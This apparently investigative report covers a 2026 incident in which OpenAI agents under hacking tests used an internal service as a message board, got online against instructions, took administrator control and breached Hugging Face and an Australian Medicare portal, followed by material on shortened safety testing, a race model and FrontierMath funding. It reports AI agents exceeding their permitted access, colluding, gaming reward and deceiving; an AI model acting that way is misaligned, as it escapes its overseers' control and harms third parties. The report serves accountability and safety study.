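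### The warnings in May and June

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, and many were not supposed to have internet access, but some of those had got online by 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company hasn't said which team this was or whom the team told.

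The observation mattered more because it came from training, which could reinforce the behaviour. OpenAI later found that models had sometimes earned reward after probing systems they were not meant to touch. This probing increased during one of the runs that produced the research model. A careful lab would have paused the affected runs, checked whether agents were gaining reward this way, and warned the people who ran the cybersecurity tests.

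On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

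It is hard to see why the run continued. The responders had identified the test correctly, so they could have known that the hacking safeguards were off and that the agents had already gone beyond their instructions. A pause would have delayed an internal test, probably by a few days. However, the responders may not have heard about the internet access in May, and may have believed that the agents could not leave OpenAI's network. They also didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service the day before. But responders found evidence of that when they investigated on 5 July, so a closer look in June might have revealed it too.

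OpenAI has not published a reason for the advice. The June alert appears in the body of the technical report, but the company left it out of the report's closing table of key events and the 16-event timeline in its blog post.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service crashed it. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. On 6 July they reported the weakness to the software's maker. This was quick and competent security work. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

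According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know at the time about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, on 27 June, but their findings either never reached those leaders or reached them without the important details. The leaders therefore dealt with a flaw in one piece of software, while the research model had been learning in training to look for such flaws.

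Before restarting, OpenAI should have used the records it already held to investigate how agents in separate sandboxes had come to work together. It could also have started with a few agents, had someone read their reasoning, and left out the tasks that no model had ever solved. Instead, according to METR, it launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and they had a new message board the same day.

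OpenAI already had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it has since improved them, knowing what to look for, so the version it had during the tests might have done worse. Some of the agents' reasoning was easy to interpret, though, such as one agent's comment about the attack on Hugging Face that "This is arguably unauthorized."

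### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data and code. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised that its own models were involved.

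Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. By then, some OpenAI staff had known for 12 days that agents under test had seized an internal system, and Hugging Face had said that an AI agent was behind the intrusion. A careful lab would have searched its test records for connections to Hugging Face that day. The need for a search is easier to see in hindsight, since other companies also run capable agents, but it would have taken little effort.

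On 19 July another alert, about unusual use of internal credentials, led staff to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. At first they saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

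The announcement said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the 19 July alert, but the alert concerned later activity in OpenAI's own systems. At a conference in August, OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton said staff had not realised that the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

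### OpenAI's defence and its admission

OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and received messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. The company is partly right, because the attack was new. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI says this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. But the conditions it lists were not rare at OpenAI. The benchmark's creators had written about impossible tasks, OpenAI chose the long running times, and its staff had seen the messages in May and June.

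OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the agents. In experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Its automatic reviewer also flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results should reassure customers, but they are a poor defence of the tests because OpenAI chose to run those without the protections. Some protections had to be off, since a filter that blocks hacking would have spoiled the measurement. But OpenAI could have left on a monitor that reads the models' reasoning and alerts a person, because such a monitor doesn't limit what the models can do.

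On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post that they "should have". It also wrote in the blog post that the incident "should never have occurred". "Should have" is the more meaningful admission, because "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as that severe. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It also paused some training and delayed releases.

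### The investigation by METR and Redwood

Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI arranged an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that had examined labs' safety claims in earlier cases. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could tell readers if it removed something important. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where they noted it.

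The limits on scope matter more than the free access. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records came from the week of 7 July. The seven agreed questions covered the agents' instructions, reasoning and actions and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour. None concerned what OpenAI's staff knew. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The public account of why staff let the June run continue and restarted the tests in July therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

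OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions, but METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn about the scoring.

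The investigators' independence is still in dispute. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR acknowledged that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. METR also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. Some readers called this arrangement unacceptable, while others replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return for more data.

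METR also disclosed that it relies on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. They probably influenced the tone more than the main findings. The bigger weakness is that the company under investigation helped decide what the investigators could ask. Shortly before agreeing to these terms, METR had published a wider list of questions for such investigations. The list included how the behaviour arose in training, which this investigation left out.

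### Similar incidents and late disclosures

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Meta said that Irregular, a contractor helping with its tests, had wrongly allowed a model to access the internet. Anthropic blamed the same mistake by Irregular for three cases in which its models hacked outside companies. Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing.

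On the public evidence, the Anthropic and Meta tests were sloppy. Someone set up the environment wrongly, and neither company is known to have continued testing after a warning. A lab is still responsible for checking a contractor's work when the test involves a model that can hack. Anthropic and OpenAI later admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

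More OpenAI cases emerged over the following months, and outsiders uncovered some of them. In early September, researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that the company's agents had reportedly made to a German-language programming wiki since mid-May. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. It said it chose not to disclose it because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) then reported evidence that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

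OpenAI published six cases on 16 September and promised to disclose such incidents more systematically, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had labelled two of the latest four "critical", but had taken months to discover and disclose them. The list includes only cases that OpenAI found and decided to publish, so the true number could be higher. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

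One of the agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, about three weeks after the internal team's observation in May. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. No public evidence shows that this agent relied on the weaknesses staff had noticed in May, so it isn't clear that acting on that warning would have prevented the breach.

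Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI first told the government about the breach 84 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days after recording it, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

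The first 55 days of the delay suggest poor monitoring, but OpenAI chose to wait the last 29. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken far too long. The government also lost time, because staff didn't see OpenAI's email until the next day and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

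OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its tests to the break-in, but Hugging Face had already found and disclosed the intrusion. The Australian government didn't know anything had happened, and OpenAI took about a month to tell it.

### Whether OpenAI was reckless

This was not research misconduct under the federal definition, because there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI fabricated, falsified or plagiarised results. Continuing the tests could still have been reckless in the ordinary sense if the people running them knew the tests might harm others.

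The June decision to let the run continue was reckless if the on-call staff knew that other agents had already reached the internet in May. If they thought the agents could not get outside OpenAI's network, they misjudged an unfamiliar situation, and "sloppy" is the fairer word.

The July restart is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a service meant to limit their access to the outside world. It repaired the flaw it had found, which is evidence that it was not indifferent. But it relied on the agents not finding another flaw in the same software, and it relaunched on a huge scale without the monitors it used elsewhere. At least one team had also seen agents reach the internet, even if the person who approved the restart had not heard about it.

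OpenAI was reckless as an organisation. Its staff collectively knew enough to stop, and a company that tests hacking agents without safeguards has to make sure warnings reach the people who approve the tests. The public evidence doesn't show that any one person knew all of this, so it doesn't support calling any individual reckless. OpenAI has admitted responding late but not being reckless, and no court or agency has made a finding.

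The notes from 27 June and the records of the 7 July approval could show who knew what. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the incident, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.

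## Competition and the time allowed for safety testing

OpenAI kept its hacking tests running after warnings, and agents in those tests later broke into Hugging Face. A lab can also take a risk by testing a new model too briefly for warning signs to appear. Since 2024, staff and outside testers have complained that labs now allow days for safety tests that once took weeks or months, and some of them blame rivalry between companies. There is fairly good evidence that tests have become shorter, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause. OpenAI provided a counterexample in September 2026, when it gave up a planned release because the model had done badly in its safety tests.

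### Nine days for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said staff had nine days to test the model's safety. Google's annual developer conference opened the day after the launch, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

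This case links a short test to a particular rival more directly than any other. But the link comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has said publicly how long the tests would have taken if Google had held its conference in June.

OpenAI was also losing safety researchers. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned that month and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term safety remained by August. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record. The departures are weak evidence about GPT-4o's tests, since many of these people studied how to control future systems and did not check products before launch.

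### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing again. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays the accounts of eight people, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI accepted that its evaluations took less time, but said this was because automated tests had made them more efficient.

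Whether that defence works depends on how many attempts testers can make in a day. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts, and a tester can make 100 attempts a day. The tester has a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour within three days and a 95% chance within thirty. If automation lets the tester run 1,000 attempts a day, the chance reaches 95% in three days. Automation helps much less with the slower parts of the job, such as working out what to look for and checking a surprising result.

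Outside testers seldom have that kind of capacity. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, reported that some now get days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model, with capped usage, so they can't make up for lost time by running more tests at once. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. That gives them a reason not to complain too loudly about short deadlines, so the public may hear about only some of them.

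### Safety documents that arrived late

Several labs have released a model before publishing their account of its safety tests. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after launch. On launch day, OpenAI had said only that the model scored no higher than "medium" in any of the company's risk categories.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. Between those dates, xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks rejected the claim that the company had not tested for dangerous abilities.

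Customers were using the models for weeks while outsiders had no results to examine, and a lab that waits can describe its tests after it has seen how the public reacts. A late document doesn't show that a lab shortened or skipped its tests, and Google and xAI may have done everything they said. Google's reply is rather weak, though, because an "experimental" model that anyone can use carries much the same risks as a finished one.

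Labs can publish safety reports on time when they choose to. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. It had more reason than usual to do so because Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In August 2026, before that launch, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of hacking concerns. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The extra monitoring it introduced added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI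 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), she said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. These results came from alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

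OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a lab in close competition can give up a release when its own tests go badly. But OpenAI probably had less to lose from cancelling than a company that was behind. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only 25 days before the decision, and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before it (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A model that deceives its users is also a poor product, and another accident would have been unusually damaging after the Hugging Face break-in.

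### A mathematical model of the race

Economists and philosophers had worried about this kind of pressure long before ChatGPT. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

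score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3, while team B has 0.5 and 0.1. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.4, so the less capable and less careful team wins. The chance of disaster is 90%, compared with 70% if A had won.

Team A would not accept this if it knew Team B's position. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so with an enmity of 1 it considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

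If both teams know everything and enmity is 1, A cuts its safety to 0.1 and scores 0.5. B could only match that score by taking no precautions, so B has nothing to gain from cutting further. A now wins, but the chance of disaster is still 90%. More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5 in this example, A could keep a safety level of 0.2.

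The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

When µ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping its precautions as by being the most capable. Raising µ to 10 makes skill matter far more, so teams gain less from taking risks and every figure falls.

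More teams usually mean more danger. If every team's capability is public, the runner-up in a crowded race is likely to be close behind, so the leader takes more risk. The exception in the table is when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The danger also rises when teams know where they and their rivals stand, which surprised the researchers. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting its precautions would win the race, and if it would have won anyway, cutting them would only add risk.

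### How far real labs fit the model

Real labs race repeatedly. Several can sell good AI systems at the same time, and a company that comes second in September may lead in November. Losing one round therefore hurts a lab much less than the model assumes, which should make labs more willing to wait. The model also treats precautions only as a delay, whereas a lab that releases an unsafe system can lose customers and face lawsuits.

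Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It assumes that only the winning team can cause a disaster, and only once its AI is finished. But OpenAI's unreleased research model helped to break into Hugging Face during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded from this that releasing a model to the public was "no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. By September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was calling for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and a long test just before launch would come too late for those.

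It is also hard to put a number on s, the chance of avoiding disaster. Cutting a test from six months to a week doesn't reduce s by the same proportion, because most of the precautions may be separate from that test.

The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not their precautions, so it doesn't justify labs keeping their evaluations secret. Meyer reported that Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, argued that companies cut corners partly because they cannot make credible promises about safety or verify each other's promises. If they could, they might agree to be more careful together. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest agreements as a way out of the equilibrium.

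### Safety policies that mention rivals

Two companies' safety rules refer to their competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the protections it then requires. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times story. It dropped mass manipulation from the most serious risks it tracks, as reported in the headline of Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

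The revision also added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that its own restraint can prevent less harm once a rival has released a dangerous system.

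That argument is sound in some cases. If anyone can already get the same dangerous help from another company's model, a strict filter on ChatGPT protects fewer people. The argument is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds to the risk of an accident.

In the example above, the clause would let team A drop from 0.3 towards B's 0.1, but not all the way. If every lab followed the clause, none would start a decline, because each may lower its standards only after another has. But one careless company could lead all the others to lower theirs. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may be changed or removed.

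Anthropic made a larger change. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. By October 2024, the policy had a footnote, similar to OpenAI's later clause, that allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without such safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

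Anthropic's stated reasons were that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

The condition about leading closely resembles the equilibrium in the race model, where a team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic would probably call the condition realistic, and it did add a duty to publish regular risk reports, which outsiders can criticise. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the lab, and the new policy removed that promise for exactly the cases where a rival is level or ahead.

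Both companies said publicly that they expected rivals' behaviour to affect how careful they could be, but neither text shows that a company shortened a particular test.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

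The open letter's signatories were concerned that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

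According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the thinking behind such appeals is that progress may soon have to slow, but slowing down alone would put any single lab at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if all held back. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

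The letter is good evidence that many people inside the labs feel unable to slow down alone. A limit on everyone's pace would also protect the companies that are already ahead, but that is unlikely to explain why more than a thousand individuals from competing firms signed. The letter concerns the speed of development as a whole, and none of the published accounts of it covers how long anyone had to test a particular model.

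### Whether competition shortened the tests

The claim that safety tests have become shorter is hard to dispute, because the reports from 2024, 2025 and 2026 agree and OpenAI accepted in 2025 that its evaluations took less time. The reports rely mostly on unnamed sources, and most concern one company, so they don't establish how testing has changed at Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter safety testing. GPT-4 had six months of testing when OpenAI had few serious rivals, while GPT-4o had nine days just before a Google event. Kokotajlo told Goldman that employees' views of what is reasonable depend partly on their incentives, and that it was therefore unsurprising that companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won. OpenAI has since said that its 2026 pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety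 checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post that Altman co-wrote in November.

But better automation would also have shortened the tests. More frequent releases would have too, because a model that differs little from the last one needs fewer new checks. Competition may be one reason labs release so often, so the causes are hard to separate. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November post by OpenAI's leaders, credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

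By this report's definitions, GPT-4o's testing was compromised if OpenAI allowed less time for it because Google was about to hold its conference. The launch was reckless if executives went ahead knowing that the testers needed longer to check a serious risk. The public evidence makes it fairly likely that the testing was compromised, but doesn't settle whether the launch was reckless.

Labs could make future cases much easier to judge by including in every system card the dates when testers received the final version, when they finished, when executives set the launch date, and when the model went on sale. They could also report how many hours people spent on testing and how much computing power it used. After a few dozen releases, anyone could check whether testing periods were shorter just before a rival's launch than at other times. If they were equally short all year, automation or frequent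 updates would explain this better than a race with any particular rival.

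## Commercial funding: FrontierMath and OpenAI's economists

A lab can influence research without falsifying data, by funding the work or employing the researchers. In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the answers. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a record score on it. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy. There is no evidence of falsified data in either case. Medical researchers have measured how sponsorship changes published results, but there doesn't seem to be an equivalent measurement for AI research.

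### Who knew about OpenAI's money

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has an answer, such as a number, that a computer can check. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, journalists reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

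OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and received both the questions and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

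Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI didn't agree until shortly before it presented its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then added the funding to its paper without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions. It disclosed both facts in late January, after contributors and outside researchers had complained.

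Many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying for their work. The contract doesn't excuse this, because Epoch AI acknowledged that it was allowed to tell them the sponsor was an AI company. If they had known, some might have refused to help a lab improve its models, or asked for a guarantee that the lab would not train on their problems.

Epoch accepted that it should have been more open. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. To keep that promise, it will have to turn down any contract that lets a sponsor delay disclosure.

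The public silence in November fits "compromised", because a sponsor's contract stopped Epoch from disclosing a fact it had asked to publish. Not telling the mathematicians looks merely sloppy, since the contract didn't require keeping it from them.

### What the held-out problems could show

Once people knew about OpenAI's access, they suspected contamination. Epoch responded that it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and that it was preparing the 50 held-out problems as a check. Outsiders couldn't verify the agreement, and the held-out set was not finished in January.

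Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that he personally believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Paul Romer quoted the post and attacked the arrangement. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that the 50 problems were no safeguard because OpenAI would have the questions and could pay mathematicians to answer them.

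The set can still expose heavy contamination, but it is too small to expose a little. A model that has learned the other 250 answers should do noticeably worse on the 50 whose answers its developer never saw. If it got 25% of the 250 right but only 10% of the 50, the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points, so the 15-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. If the scores were 25% and 20%, the standard error would be about six points, which is larger than the gap.

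Romer is right that the set couldn't stop a company determined to cheat. But it would have to hire skilled mathematicians for the purpose and rely on all of them to keep quiet, which seems a large risk for 50 questions. Keeping the questions secret as well would have been safer, but not completely safe, because Epoch has to send them to a company's servers whenever it tests that company's model.

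Romer also thought that Glazer had misjudged OpenAI's incentives. Glazer had written that OpenAI had no reason to lie about its own tests, presumably because others would eventually find out. Romer replied that in a market where one firm may end up dominant, a firm only has to hide a lie until its competitors can no longer catch up. This is a fair account of why OpenAI might be tempted to lie, but it isn't evidence that it did. Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently.

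### From 25% to 10%

In the December livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted by BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the processing a model does while answering, so he meant that OpenAI had let o3 work unusually long or make many attempts.

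OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch reported that the released model scored about 10%. Gülen (2025) points out that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI had therefore not hidden the lower figure, but most people remembered the 25%.

OpenAI tested a pre-release version of the model that used more computing power than the released one. It also used an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark, with 180 problems according to systems-analysis.ru, while Epoch used about 290. If the model and the difficulty had been the same, a gap of 15 points would be about four standard errors, so luck in the choice of questions can't account for it. The extra computing power probably explains much of the difference, but the public figures don't separate its effect from that of the change in problems.

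Epoch's lower score is also the best evidence that OpenAI didn't simply train o3 on the answers. A model that had memorised the solutions to most of the benchmark should have scored far above 10%, or even 25%. Indirect use of the problems is harder to rule out. A lab can compare two training methods on a private set of problems and keep the one that scores higher, without training on the problems themselves. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

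Even if that denial is true, OpenAI's access gave it an advantage over rivals, which had to ask Epoch to use the benchmark. OpenAI could run it internally as often as it liked, with any settings, and choose when to announce a score.

### How FrontierMath works now

By May 2026 the benchmark had grown to 350 problems, including 50 especially hard ones known as Tier 4. That month Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final share was higher, at 42%. On 12 June Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

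If the recorded answer to a problem was wrong, a model that solved it correctly got no credit, so some earlier scores were probably too low. Epoch could also use the wrong answers to test for contamination, by checking its old test logs for models that reproduced many of them. Two mathematicians, or two models, are unlikely to arrive independently at the same wrong number, so a model that repeated many of these errors may have seen the answer key.

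OpenAI still has an advantage over other labs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark was built with OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of it. This disclosure now appears on the same page as the scores, which is a clear improvement on November 2024.

Epoch AI needs such sponsors less than it once did. Its list of donors shows two grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving: $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath and $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. Epoch has also built a newer part of the benchmark from problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, so a sponsor can't obtain the answers in advance. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, it accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can check.

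### OpenAI's economists

Epoch was at least free to publish a low score for its sponsor's model, whereas economists employed by a lab need the company's permission to publish anything.

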